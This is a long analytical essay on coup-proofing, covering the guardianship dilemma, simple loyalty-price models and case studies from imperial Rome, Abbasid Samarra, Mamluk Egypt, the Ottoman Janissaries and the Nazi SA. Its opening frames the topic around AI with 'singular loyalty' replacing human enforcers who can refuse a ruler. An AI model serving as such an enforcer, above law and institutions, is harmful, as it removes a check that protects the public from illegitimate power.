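# Coup-proofing and parallel loyal forces: what rulers gained and lost by replacing unreliable enforcers, and how AI differs

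## Why rulers depend on enforcers and how they try to escape it

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the ruler. Rulers took such measures long before the term existed. Roman emperors kept their own guard in the capital, Ottoman sultans raised corps of slave soldiers, and twentieth-century dictators set up party militias and secret police alongside their armies. They did so because rulers depend on enforcers whom they often have good reason to distrust. Enforcers are the soldiers, police officers, civil servants and others who carry out a ruler's orders by force or by official act. No ruler can collect taxes, hold a border or clear protesters from a square without them.

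Artificial intelligence may change how rulers depend on enforcers. Soldiers and officials want pay, need persuading, and can refuse. An AI system with singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person or a small group above law and institutions, might do some of their work without these constraints. How much this would free a ruler depends on the terms on which human enforcers have served.

### Overthrow and refusal

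Enforcers can ruin a ruler by overthrow, which means seizing his place or helping someone else seize it. They can also ruin him by refusal, when they don't carry out an order but make no attempt to take power themselves. A ruler can fall without a coup if his garrison stays in its barracks while a crowd walks into the palace. Defection goes further than refusal, because the enforcers join the ruler's opponents.

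*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, argues that an army endangers a regime only by acting against it, while security services endanger it by doing nothing, since only police in daily contact with the population can notice unrest before it turns into insurrection. This works as a rule of thumb in quiet times, but once the police have lost control of the streets and the ruler sends for troops, a passive army is as dangerous to him as a passive police force.

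Measures that reduce one danger can increase the other. Sudduth's review of the research, *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016), separates measures that reduce an army's ability to stage a coup from those that reduce its wish to. Splitting the forces, rotating commanders and purging officers reduce the ability, but they also leave the army less fit to fight rebels or foreign enemies. Pilster and Böhmelt, whose study she reviews, found that in battles between 1965 and 1999, the more an attacking state had coup-proofed itself relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each defender killed. Pay and equipment reduce the wish, but they make the army better able to take over if it changes its mind. Sudduth therefore uses the word coup-proofing only for the first group, while Quinlivan's wider usage also includes money.

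### Quinlivan's five elements

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, soldiers attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. Attempts then became rare in Iraq and Syria, which had been two of the world's most coup-prone states. Quinlivan attributes the change to five things that the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia had in common.

These rulers filled the posts that matter in a coup with people bound to them by family, tribe or sect, but the size of such groups limits how many trusted men a ruler can recruit. The Alawites, the religious minority of Syria's president Hafez al-Asad, made up 12 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, while a conflict like the one in Northern Ireland can require 20. A trusted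 minority can therefore just about police a country if nearly all its men serve, but it cannot also fill a large army. Supplying the 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of a single division would take every man of that age from a community of more than 70,000, so a ruler who expects a serious war has to recruit well beyond the people he trusts.

The second element is the parallel force, an armed body outside the regular army's chain of command that answers to the ruler or the ruling party. Using such forces to check the army is called counterbalancing. Quinlivan argues that a parallel force must be strong enough and close enough to engage disloyal troops near the centres of power, though it need not be able to win a civil war. It also needs the same heavy weapons as the army, or officers planning a coup will disregard it. The Saudi National Guard, for example, draws on tribes that stood by the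 kingdom's founder in a 1929 revolt. Its main garrisons lie between the capital and the regular army, which the government moved to the borders.

In Syria, one parallel force became a danger to President Asad, who kept power because he had others. He had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, and when Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and part of an armoured division. The two sides faced off for more than a month in early 1984, until Rifaat backed down in a meeting with his brother.

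Rulers apply the same idea to information by setting up overlapping security agencies. Several services watch the army and one another, and each reports directly to the ruler, so he doesn't depend on any one of them for information. Asad reportedly accepted telephone calls from only three or four security chiefs. When there is only one service, no one watches its head, and in Iraq in 1973 a security chief in that position nearly carried out a coup.

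Quinlivan argues that expertise in the regular army belongs on this list, even though skill might seem to make an officer a more dangerous plotter. A trained officer sees the risks of an operation and knows how much force it needs. If he may have to defeat a parallel force, he will want several times its strength. That requires more units, more conspirators and more messages between them, and each message gives the security services another chance to discover him. Meanwhile, the ruler tries to break down the officers' loyalty to one another as a group.

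The fifth element is money, which came from oil in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The Saudi state subsidises the tribes through the National Guard, so whole communities live partly off their membership of a loyal force. Syria had less cash, so it used import licences as rewards and let security officials profit from smuggling out of Lebanon, which gave them another reason to want to keep their posts.

Protecting a ruler from coups could weaken his army in war. Shortly before the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that would lead its attack. Syria gave them to two armoured divisions and the Republican Guard, and sent other divisions with older tanks to make the first assault. Most of Syria's new tanks fought later, in desperate attempts to break through after the attack had lost the advantage of surprise.

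Quinlivan bases his claim that the five elements work on the survival of three regimes that used them. Three survivors cannot show which element mattered, or how many rulers did the same and fell. De Bruin's later book on counterbalancing (introduced in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*) covers more cases and finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

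### The price of a loyal guard

All these arrangements stem from the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) begins with Machiavelli's version, in which an able mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness at his employer's expense and an incapable one will lose the war.

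A little arithmetic makes the dilemma more exact. Let V be what power is worth to the guard, p the chance that its coup succeeds, c the penalty if the coup fails, and w what the ruler gives the guard for staying loyal. A coup brings V with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p. The guard therefore stays loyal if

w ≥ pV − (1 − p)c

The right-hand side is the loyalty price, the least a ruler must pay a force so that it does not expect to gain more from a coup. If V is 100 and c is 20, a guard with a 0.3 chance of success costs 30 − 14 = 16. A guard with a 0.6 chance costs 60 − 8 = 52, so doubling the chance of success more than triples the price. A guard certain to succeed would cost 100, the full value of power, and one with less than a one-in-six chance would stay loyal without payment.

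This is a simplified illustration. Real guards do not decide as one person, they can only guess at p, and many stay loyal out of faith or habit. But the formula separates the things a ruler can change. Raising the penalty c to 100 lowers the stronger guard's price from 52 to 20. If a rival force instead reduces the guard's chance of success from 0.6 back to 0.3, the ruler saves 36 but has to pay the rival its own loyalty price. The ruler still gains as long as that price is below 36 and the two forces do not combine.

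Pay and power are also harder to separate than in the formula. A ruler who pays his guard in weapons and budgets raises p along with w, and Sudduth cites statistical studies in which higher military spending is associated with a higher probability of successful coups. The guard must also believe that the pay will continue. In Besley and Robinson's model of how civilian governments can control an effective army (*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, 2010), as McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, a ruler who cannot commit to a high enough wage does best to keep the army small and accept the weakness. Some rulers can make this promise more credibly. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, attribute the long life of regimes founded in rebellion to deals between the leader and his commanders, which both sides find credible because they fought a long war together.

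McMahon and Slantchev add an outside enemy, which gives a reason to doubt the dilemma in its usual form. A general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies and has to beat them to enjoy ruling, so a grave threat can keep him loyal. In an illustrative example, the full benefit of ruling is 1. The general enjoys 0.5 under the present order, has a 0.75 chance of succeeding in a coup, and loses 0.1 by attempting one, whether or not it succeeds. If his army has a 0.8 chance of beating the enemy, loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to him and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.50, so he rebels. If the chance is only 0.3, loyalty is worth 0.15 and a coup 0.125, so he stays loyal.

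In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a combination of benefits and limits that prevents a coup, sometimes by leaving the army too weak for its task. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger arms his general against a weak enemy, and the general is then free to overthrow him.

### Standing aside

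Besides staging a coup, soldiers can abandon a ruler by declining to stop a popular uprising or a rebellion. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) includes this option and argues that dictators fear competent armies less because they might stage a coup than because they often survive a change of regime intact. An army that expects to keep its barracks and budget under a new government has little reason to defend the current ruler.

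Extending the earlier figures shows the effect, though this calculation is not Paine's own. Suppose a ruler pays his guard 52, the full amount needed to prevent a coup, and then faces a crowd. If the guard fights, it has a 0.7 chance of saving him, and if he falls anyway it gets nothing, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 52, or about 36. If the opposition would keep the guard on at 40, the guard stands aside. The ruler would have had to pay about 57 (40 ÷ 0.7) to make it fight. But if the opposition means to destroy the officers along with the ruler, the 40 becomes zero and the guard fights at any wage. This is Paine's exception: a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime.

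Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about how outside threats affect the army's loyalty because they assume different things about what happens to the army if the ruler falls. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general whom the outsiders defeat ends up with nothing, so a strong enemy frightens him into loyalty. In Paine's, the army may outlive the ruler, so a strong enemy need not have that effect. McMahon and Slantchev's assumption seems reasonable for a foreign invasion, but Paine's fits better when a crowd wants a different president. A ruler facing such a crowd can be safe from coups and still find nobody willing to shoot at it.

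### Loyalty against competence

Rulers who choose enforcers for loyalty tend to get less able people, which theorists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this formally in a 2011 article on dictators and their viziers. In their model, a competent vizier is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemy is, and so better at judging when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler therefore chooses a less competent vizier, who is more loyal and cheaper to hire, but not a wholly incompetent one, because a vizier who cannot tell a weak enemy from a strong one wastes resources on both. Alexei Zakharov's 2016 article focuses on subordinates' outside options. An able official whom the next ruler would also want to employ has less to lose if the current ruler falls.

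McMahon and Slantchev argue instead that a ruler should hire the best general he can find and give him fewer troops, because skill and resources both raise an army's chance of winning but only resources cost the ruler anything. This holds if skill only makes a general better at fighting. It is much less convincing if skill also helps him judge when to change sides or get a job with the ruler's successor. Egorov and Sonin and Zakharov include these two effects in their models. The rulers Quinlivan studied seem to have compromised by putting trusted relatives in the posts that mattered for a coup and giving the regular army's officers real training.

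### Four devices

Rulers have built mostly four kinds of substitute for unreliable enforcers, and many used several at once. A palace guard is small, so the ruler can afford to pay each member well, but no other armed group is as close to him. Outsiders, such as slave soldiers and foreign mercenaries, have no kin or following in the country, so they would find it hard to rule in their own name and have less to gain from a coup. They can also expect little from the ruler's successor.

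Members of party militias owe their standing to the party and may lose it if the party falls. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* links the creation of such forces to the army's professionalism and discipline. Where officers are professional and disciplined, their commanders can make a believable promise to support a dictator who shares power with them. Where they are not, no commander can promise the others' support, and the dictator often builds a mass party or a paramilitary force as a counterweight. Rival services, the fourth device, make any one force less likely to act alone, because its officers must either win over the others or fight them. The ruler must then reward several forces for their loyalty and keep them from reaching an agreement without him.

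## Palace guards in Rome, Samarra and Istanbul

Roman emperors, Abbasid caliphs and Ottoman sultans all kept a guard close to the palace, and guardsmen killed or deposed rulers in all three states. The emperors recruited mostly in Italy and relied on high pay. The caliphs and sultans also isolated their guards. They took soldiers from distant countries, or boys from Christian villages, and cut them off from their families so that only the ruler could feed, promote or protect them. Isolated guards served loyally, sometimes for generations, but they also turned on their rulers, and not always because the isolation had broken down.

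### Rome

Augustus became the first Roman emperor in 27 BC, after six decades in which generals repeatedly led their legions against the capital. He posted the legions to the frontiers and kept nine cohorts of better-paid soldiers, the Praetorian Guard, for his own protection. The biographer Suetonius writes that Augustus never kept more than three of these cohorts in Rome, gave those no permanent camp, and lodged the rest in nearby towns. Augustus later divided the command between two prefects, neither of them a senator. He also had a German bodyguard, and the city's police cohorts and fire watch answered to other officers.

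His successor Tiberius let most of this lapse. By about AD 23 the guard had a single prefect, Sejanus, who brought the cohorts together in one walled camp of 440 by 380 metres at the edge of the city. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus wanted the men to receive orders at the same moment and to gain confidence from seeing their own numbers. The move made a coup by the guard more likely to succeed, which raised the price of its loyalty. Tiberius had to pay in 31, when he decided to remove Sejanus. He secretly appointed a new prefect, who promised the guardsmen money and sent them back to camp while the fire watch surrounded the building where the Senate was about to arrest Sejanus. Each guardsman received 4,000 sesterces for not taking Sejanus's side.

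In January AD 41, officers of the guard killed the emperor Caligula. Senators talked of restoring the republic, but guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and took him to their camp. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Claudius*, Claudius told the Senate that the soldiers were holding him by force. The next day, with the senators still quarrelling and a crowd outside calling for one ruler, he let the troops swear allegiance to him and promised each man 15,000 sesterces. Josephus, a Jewish historian writing half a century later, gives the sum as 20,000. A guardsman earned roughly 3,000 a year.

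Suetonius calls Claudius the first of the Caesars to buy his soldiers' loyalty with a bribe. The modern historian Scullard notes that such payments had precedents, and adds that, besides the money, the guardsmen had an interest in there continuing to be emperors. A republic would have had no use for an imperial guard, so officers of the guard could kill one emperor while the guard as a whole protected the office.

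An emperor who refused to pay the guard took a great risk. In 68 the prefect Nymphidius Sabinus persuaded the guard to abandon Nero by promising each man 30,000 sesterces in the name of Galba, a provincial governor. Galba took the throne but refused to pay, saying he was used to levying soldiers, not buying them. The guard went over to a rival and killed Galba in January 69. The biographer Plutarch, who records the sum, thought no emperor could have raised the money without doing great harm.

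The best-known sale of the throne took place in 193. Conspirators had murdered the emperor Commodus on the last night of 192. They feared the guard so much that they wrapped his body in bed linen and had two slaves carry it past the sentries as laundry, according to Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire*. The new emperor, Pertinax, promised the guardsmen 12,000 sesterces each and then tried to restore discipline. Guardsmen killed him after less than three months. His father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was in the camp and offered the soldiers money for the throne, while a rich senator named Didius Julianus bid from outside the wall. Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces, and Julianus went straight to 25,000, holding up his fingers to show the amount.

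Besides offering money, Julianus warned the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax if he became emperor. They accepted Julianus on condition that he leave Sulpicianus unharmed and appoint two prefects of their choice (Ancient Origins, *Didius Julianus, the Man Who Bought the Roman Empire*). The guardsmen had just killed an emperor and needed a successor who would not punish them, and Julianus had no family reason to seek revenge.

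| Year | Who offered the money | Sesterces per guardsman | Ancient writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Augustus, in his will | 1,000 | Tacitus |
| 31 | Tiberius, after the fall of Sejanus | 4,000 | Suetonius |
| 41 | Claudius | 15,000 or 20,000 | Suetonius; Josephus |
| 54 | Nero | the same as Claudius | Tacitus |
| 68 | Nymphidius, in Galba's name | 30,000, never paid | Plutarch |
| 193, January | Pertinax | 12,000 | Cassius Dio |
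| 193, March | Didius Julianus | 25,000 | Cassius Dio |

These figures are only moderately reliable. Suetonius wrote some eighty years after Claudius's accession, though he had worked as a secretary in the palace. The best witness for 193 is the senator Cassius Dio, who was in Rome and attended the Senate's meeting on the night of the sale. But he despised Julianus, and this part of his *Roman History* survives mainly in an eleventh-century abridgement. In another ancient version, Julianus bid under pressure. Because Dio was a contemporary, his account makes it hard to accept the nineteenth-century historian Niebuhr's doubt that an auction took place at all.

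Ancient writers also disagree about whether the soldiers got their money. Herodian says Julianus could not pay, while *The Life of Didius Julianus* reports that he paid 30,000, more than he had promised. The *Life* belongs to a late Roman collection of imperial biographies that contains many inventions. We can safely conclude that new emperors were expected to offer several years' pay. The sums did not rise steadily, since Pertinax offered less than Claudius had a century and a half earlier. They seem to have depended on how badly each candidate needed the guard's support at the time.

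Julianus lasted 66 days. The frontier armies had their own candidates, and the guard that chose him in Rome could not defeat the Danube legions under Septimius Severus. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade unarmed, surrounded them with his own troops, dismissed them and banned them from coming within a hundred miles of the city. He then formed a larger guard of picked legionaries and stationed a legion in the hills about 20 kilometres from Rome.

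The men who had marched with Severus first demanded 10,000 sesterces each, the sum that the future Augustus had paid his troops in 43 BC. Cassius Dio complains that people had mistaken that payment for one owed to any legion that entered Rome under arms. Severus paid his men much less. His new guard killed the emperor Elagabalus in 222, one of its own prefects a few years later, and two more emperors in 238. Severus had replaced every man in the guard, but the new men were also armed and close to the emperor, so they had the same opportunities as the old ones.

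By AD 300, emperors spent most of their time near the frontiers with field armies and other escorts, and the Praetorians in Rome had lost their importance. In 306, when the senior emperor Galerius was trying to disband what remained of them, they proclaimed Maxentius emperor. Constantine beat him outside Rome in October 312, abolished the guard and pulled down the defences of its camp. He could do this because he did not live in Rome or rely on the Praetorians for protection.

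### Samarra

The Abbasid caliphs had trouble with soldiers whose ties to the capital were too strong. Their troops in Baghdad descended from the army that had brought the dynasty to power in 750. These men had houses, relatives and political allies in the city, and in a civil war that began in 811 they fought for one caliph against the brother who eventually defeated him. A third brother, al-Mu'tasim, began buying Turkish slaves from Central Asia a few years later and had several thousand by the time he became caliph in 833.

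Slaves of this kind spoke another language and had no relatives in Iraq who might draw them into a plot. But they rode down people in the streets of Baghdad, and residents killed some of them in return. In 836 al-Mu'tasim moved the court to Samarra, a new city about 125 kilometres up the Tigris. The ninth-century geographer al-Ya'qubi writes that al-Mu'tasim settled the Turks there in quarters well away from the markets and other people. The caliph bought slave women for them to marry, gave the women regular stipends, and forbade the soldiers to marry into local families.

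The arrangement protected al-Mu'tasim himself. In 838 officers from the older army plotted to replace him with his nephew, and he caught and killed them. He died of natural causes in 842, as did his son al-Wathiq in 847. But al-Wathiq had named no heir, and Turkish commanders joined the officials who chose the next caliph, al-Mutawakkil, only fourteen years after al-Mu'tasim's accession.

Al-Mutawakkil tried to reverse this. He had a leading Turkish commander killed, recruited other troops and briefly moved his court to Damascus. In 861 he ordered that estates belonging to another commander, Wasif, be confiscated. By then he had also humiliated his eldest son, whose accession would suit the Turks. A group of Turkish guards killed al-Mutawakkil in his palace one night that December.

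The son died after six months, perhaps of poison. The commanders then chose al-Musta'in, fought a war against him when he fled to Baghdad, and had him killed after he abdicated in 866. Soldiers seized his successor, al-Mu'tazz, in 869 when he could not pay what they demanded, and he died in captivity. Al-Muhtadi tried to set the commanders against one another and was killed in 870. In less than nine years, the guard had removed four of five caliphs.

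The Turks' isolation had little time to break down before 861, so Samarra counts against the view that a better-isolated guard would have stayed loyal. The Turks had only their pay and estates, which a hostile caliph could take away, so they could not leave the choice of caliph to others as a soldier with a farm and a family could. Confining them to their own quarters also kept them close to one another and let them organise without outsiders.

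The state suffered as well. The chronicler al-Tabari reports an estimate that the troops' yearly pay was twice the annual land tax. That may be exaggerated, but the treasury clearly could not cover the cost. While the commanders fought over the capital, the caliphs lost control of provinces. From 868 Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish slave soldier, ruled Egypt with increasing independence. Order returned after 870, when the new caliph's brother al-Muwaffaq won the support of the Turks. He could ensure that they were paid, and he led them in person in a long war against rebels in southern Iraq.

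### Slave soldiers who took the throne in Egypt

Mamluk, the usual Arabic word for a slave soldier, means "owned". *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) uses "mamlukism" for the reliance on military slaves imported from non-Muslim lands, and treats it as the standard way medieval sultans raised armies. It relays the argument that a slave soldier had a place in the state only through the ruler. This made him very useful to the ruler while he obeyed, but more dangerous if he stopped obeying.

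In practice, a mamluk, or slave soldier, was loyal to the man who had bought, trained and freed him. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240, bought a large regiment of Turks after other troops had deserted him, and housed them on an island in the Nile. They stayed with him until he died in 1249, during a war against French crusaders. His son Turanshah arrived with his own followers and began giving them the best posts. Ayyub's mamluks killed Turanshah in 1250, within weeks of helping to defeat the crusaders.

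These former slave soldiers then ruled Egypt and Syria in their own name until 1517, something outsiders are supposed to find difficult. Ötenkaya's *Legitimizing the Mamluk Sultanate* (2025) traces how they justified their rule. They had beaten both the crusaders and the Mongols, they allied themselves with religious scholars, and they kept up ties with the Abbasid caliphate, a branch of which they had installed in Cairo. Military success and religious approval made up for the foreign birth and slave origins that had seemed to rule them out as sultans.

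Once the mamluks became rulers, they faced the same problem as Turanshah. A sultan's own mamluks owed his son nothing, and every new sultan wanted to buy and promote his own men. *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate* (2022) describes attitudes to the succession as ambiguous throughout the period. Broadbridge's study of the years 1250 to 1290 shows that some of the first sultans tried to found dynasties. She also finds that mamluks brought in their relatives from abroad as free people, through the same merchants who had sold the soldiers. Even the first generation was therefore undoing the separation from kin that had made slaves attractive as guards.

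One family did hold the title for a long time. After Sultan al-Nasir Muhammad died in 1341, eight sons, two grandsons and two great-grandsons succeeded him over the next four decades, averaging about three and a half years each. Historians usually describe them as puppets whom the amirs, the senior commanders, enthroned and removed as they liked. *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets* (Bauden 2009) examines how that situation came about and why it lasted. Any general account of Mamluk politics is provisional. Humphreys (2005) calls knowledge of the field "at best a patchwork", despite unusually rich sources.

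### Istanbul

The early Ottoman sultans depended on Turkish frontier lords and on cavalrymen who held land and had their own followers. In the later fourteenth century the sultans set up an infantry corps, the Janissaries, recruited at first from prisoners of war and soon through the devshirme, a levy of boys from Christian families in the Balkans and later Anatolia. Every few years officials took perhaps one boy for every forty households. The boys converted to Islam and spent several years working for Turkish farmers and learning Turkish from them before joining the corps. The ablest went to the palace schools and could rise to be grand vizier.

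A serving Janissary lived in barracks, could not marry or pass his place to a son, and was not supposed to practise a trade. In one respect this system was stronger than al-Mu'tasim's, because each generation of guards came from outside and no family could build a claim on the corps. It also produced some of the best infantry in Europe. But it did not keep the Janissaries out of politics, even while the rules were still largely in force. They expected a payment at every accession, much as the Praetorians had, and in 1512 they helped Prince Selim force his father, Bayezid II, off the throne.

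The rules broke down during the sixteenth century. Sultans allowed first some and then most Janissaries to marry, and married men wanted places for their sons. Long wars required more infantry than the levy could supply. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to nearly 38,000 in 1609, and many of the new recruits were Muslims who had bought or talked their way in. Inflation reduced the value of a soldier's pay, so Janissaries opened shops, joined guilds and charged merchants for protection. By the eighteenth century the levy had ended. People traded the certificates that entitled a Janissary to pay, and many holders never went to war.

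Each of these changes solved an immediate problem for a sultan, usually a shortage of men or money. Together they turned a guard with no ties in the capital into a large part of the city's male population, with an interest in prices, taxes and who sat on the throne. Janissaries could now close the markets and gather a crowd, and they had much to lose from any reform of the army.

Osman II was the first sultan to die for threatening the Janissaries. He blamed them for a failed campaign against Poland in 1621, and the next spring he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca. Many in Istanbul believed he really meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria. The Janissaries revolted, put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and helped imprison Osman. Officials of the new government had him strangled at seventeen. Janissaries helped depose four more sultans over the following century or so, and each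 time the throne went to another member of the same family. Nobody outside the house of Osman had a recognised claim to the throne, so the most a Janissary could win was a different sultan and another accession payment.

Selim III built the replacement that Osman was suspected of planning. From the 1790s he raised a separate infantry corps, the New Order, with European drill, its own barracks and its own treasury. It had more than 20,000 men by 1806, but opposition in the Balkans stopped Selim from extending it there that summer. In May 1807 auxiliary troops who manned the forts along the Bosphorus killed an official who tried to put them into the new uniforms, then marched on the city, where the Janissaries joined them. The New Order nearly met Quinlivan's test of strength and nearness for a parallel force, but Selim did not send it against the rebels. He gave in and disbanded it, and they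 deposed him anyway, with a ruling from the chief religious authority to justify it.

His cousin Mahmud II came to the throne in 1808. Janissaries soon killed the grand vizier who had put him there and destroyed another new corps. Mahmud saved himself by having his brother killed, which left the rebels with no other male of the dynasty to put in his place. He then waited almost eighteen years, during which he appointed Janissary officers loyal to him, enlarged the artillery and courted the religious scholars who had helped to bring down Selim.

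In May 1826 Mahmud ordered the Janissaries to supply men for a new unit trained in modern drill. They rebelled in June, as he probably expected. The artillery and other loyal troops, along with armed students and townspeople, attacked the Janissaries' barracks with cannon and killed several thousand. Mahmud then abolished the corps and set up a new army.

Mahmud had broken the guard but had hardly anything ready to defend the empire with. Russia went to war with him in 1828, and the next year its army took Edirne, some 200 kilometres from Istanbul. In 1832 his own governor of Egypt destroyed an Ottoman army in Anatolia. Mahmud had to let Russian troops land on the Bosphorus in 1833 to protect his capital.

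### Did slave soldiers shorten reigns?

Monarchs elsewhere also died violently, so stories of murdered caliphs and sultans cannot show that their guards made them less secure than other kings. Blaydes and Chaney tried to measure the difference by comparing the reigns of monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world up to 1500. They found that kings and sultans lasted about equally long in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later came to reign longer. They trace this to how rulers raised armies. European kings could not afford to pay troops from taxes, so they granted land to mounted warriors, who could then resist the king and bargain with him. Sultans who bought soldiers abroad needed local notables less, so the sultans and notables did not develop settled limits on royal power, and politics stayed less stable.

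The online appendix to *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* compares the probability that Western European and Muslim rulers were deposed, using 1,574 observations. Each figure below is the European probability minus the Muslim one, so a negative number means that European rulers were less likely to be deposed.

| Century | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 700s | +14 | 7 |
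| 800s | +10 | 4 |
| 900s | −27 | 4 |
| 1000s | −14 | 8 |
| 1100s | −21 | 9 |
| 1200s | −18 | 7 |
| 1300s | −21 | 3 |
| 1400s | −35 | 16 |

The gap after 900 is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Blaydes and Chaney find no systematic relation between a state's size and the length of reigns after 1000, which counts against state size as an explanation for the gap. They also looked at Japan, where a form of feudalism developed without any Muslim influence. Reign lengths there changed around 1142, roughly when feudal institutions emerged, although the result passes only the looser of two common statistical tests. The Japanese case bears on the effects of feudalism, because it offers no contrast with slave soldiers.

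A small model in the appendix gives one reason landless soldiers might be more dangerous. In the model, soldiers hold a share γ of a country's output through land the ruler cannot touch, and a revolt succeeds with probability π. Rebels divide everything if they succeed and lose what they had if they fail. If the ruler gives them nothing beyond their land, they revolt when π is greater than γ. Soldiers who hold 40 percent of output would therefore not revolt with a 30 percent chance of success. Outsiders may have less to gain from a coup, but in the model those without land would revolt at the same odds because they have nothing to lose.

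The result depends partly on the model giving the ruler only two choices, to share his income equally with every soldier or to keep all of it. Because the army is large, he always keeps it. If he could offer any sum, and landless soldiers had a 30 percent chance of a successful revolt, 30 percent of output would buy them off and leave him a certain 70 percent. Refusing to pay would give him a 70 percent chance of keeping everything, which is worth the same on average, so a cautious ruler would pay. (This extension is not in the appendix.) Real slave soldiers did receive pay, often a great deal. The model fits al-Mu'tazz, who had run out of money, much better than it fits al-Mu'tasim.

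The statistics have a more basic weakness. The table compares two regions, not armies with and without slave soldiers, so any other difference between the regions could produce the same gap. The definition of deposition also includes conquest, so a sultan who lost his kingdom to the Mongols counts the same as one whose guards strangled him.

Rules of succession are a serious rival explanation. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell argue that a ruler without a clear successor gives his elite little reason to stay loyal, because he may not be around to reward them. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* sets their work beside Blaydes and Chaney's. European kingdoms increasingly let the eldest son inherit, while succession in Muslim states usually remained open among several relatives. The Samarra commanders first influenced who took the throne when a caliph died without naming an heir, and Egypt's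 sultans never settled who should succeed them. Slave soldiers and unclear succession probably made each other worse, and a comparison of two regions cannot separate their effects.

*Feudalism as a contested concept*, an essay whose author admires Blaydes and Chaney's article, reports that historians have mostly ignored it. Many medievalists reject the word feudalism. Elizabeth Brown objected in 1974 that it had too many meanings, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the system it describes. The essay also disputes some of the article's dates. Blaydes and Chaney connect the rise of landed knights with Charlemagne, who died in 814, and with the charge of heavy cavalry. But rulers levied troops from landholders long before him, and the cavalry charge dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century, after the gap in the table had opened. The dates fit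 better on the Muslim side, where slave armies spread from the caliphs to other courts after al-Mu'tasim's reign.

The data stop at 1500, so they leave out nearly all the Janissary revolts. The later Janissaries also do not fit the contrast between slave soldiers and local notables, because by the seventeenth century they had property, families and allies among the townspeople and religious scholars. The historian Baki Tezcan has argued that they became a check on the sultan's power, comparable in some ways to the checks on kings in Europe. If he is right, the Janissaries' local ties gave the Ottoman Empire some of the bargaining between ruler and subjects that Blaydes and Chaney find missing in states with slave armies. The sultans saw it as disobedience, and Mahmud ended it in 1826 by turning cannon on the Janissaries.

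## The SA, the SS and the parallel state in Nazi Germany

Mahmud II destroyed his old guard to build a modern army. Adolf Hitler, who became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, turned on his own party militia to keep the support of the army he had inherited. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The German Military and Hitler* notes that many of the army's leaders shared Hitler's wish to rearm but distrusted his radicalism. He also inherited a civil service that had worked for the republic he meant to abolish. Over the next eleven years the Nazis put the police under party control, set up party offices that competed with the ministries, and raised a second army. They still depended on soldiers, officials and policemen who often had little to do with the party.

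### The SA and the army

The SA (Sturmabteilung, or Storm Troopers) was the Nazi Party's militia. It guarded the party's meetings, broke up those of other parties and fought opponents in the streets. According to the museum's *The SA*, it grew from 60,000 members in 1930 to 445,000 in August 1932 and 4 million by April 1934. The museum's *Röhm Purge* gives a figure of nearly three million for June 1934, perhaps because not every count includes the veterans' leagues and reservists the SA had absorbed. The SA was roughly thirty to forty times as large as the 100,000-man army the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany, though the army had secretly begun to grow.

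Few SA men had military weapons, and most had joined after Hitler took office. Fraenkel (1941), in *The Dual State*, judged the SA's fighting power in February 1933 negligible compared with that of the police and the army. He thought the SA became useful through the emergency decree that President Hindenburg signed on 28 February, after an arson attack on the parliament building. The decree suspended civil liberties and left Nazi ministers, rather than the generals, in charge of restoring order. Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, had just enrolled tens of thousands of SA and other nationalist militiamen as auxiliary police. They could now arrest and beat opponents with the authority of the state.

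The SA's men in Berlin had already turned on the party, ransacking its offices in the city twice in 1930 and 1931. Their commander, Walter Stennes, resented the limits the party placed on them. Hitler expelled Stennes and put Ernst Röhm, an old friend and former army captain, in charge of the SA. Röhm wanted the SA to absorb the army and replace its officer corps. He also talked of a "second revolution" against the conservative elites who were sharing power with Hitler.

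The generals threatened to overthrow Hitler's government and impose martial law unless he eliminated the SA. Göring conspired with Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich, who led a smaller party force called the SS, to plant evidence that Röhm was planning a coup. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that Röhm had no such plan and that Hitler knew it.

Hitler therefore had to choose between a loyal militia that could not win a war and an army of doubtful loyalty that could. He intended to conquer territory, which required trained officers. The army could also remove him, whereas SA men who lost Röhm would have no other patron to turn to. The SA's loyalty price was low because its huge membership gave it little chance of succeeding in a coup, so Hitler could risk offending it. The army demanded much more for its loyalty, including Röhm's removal.

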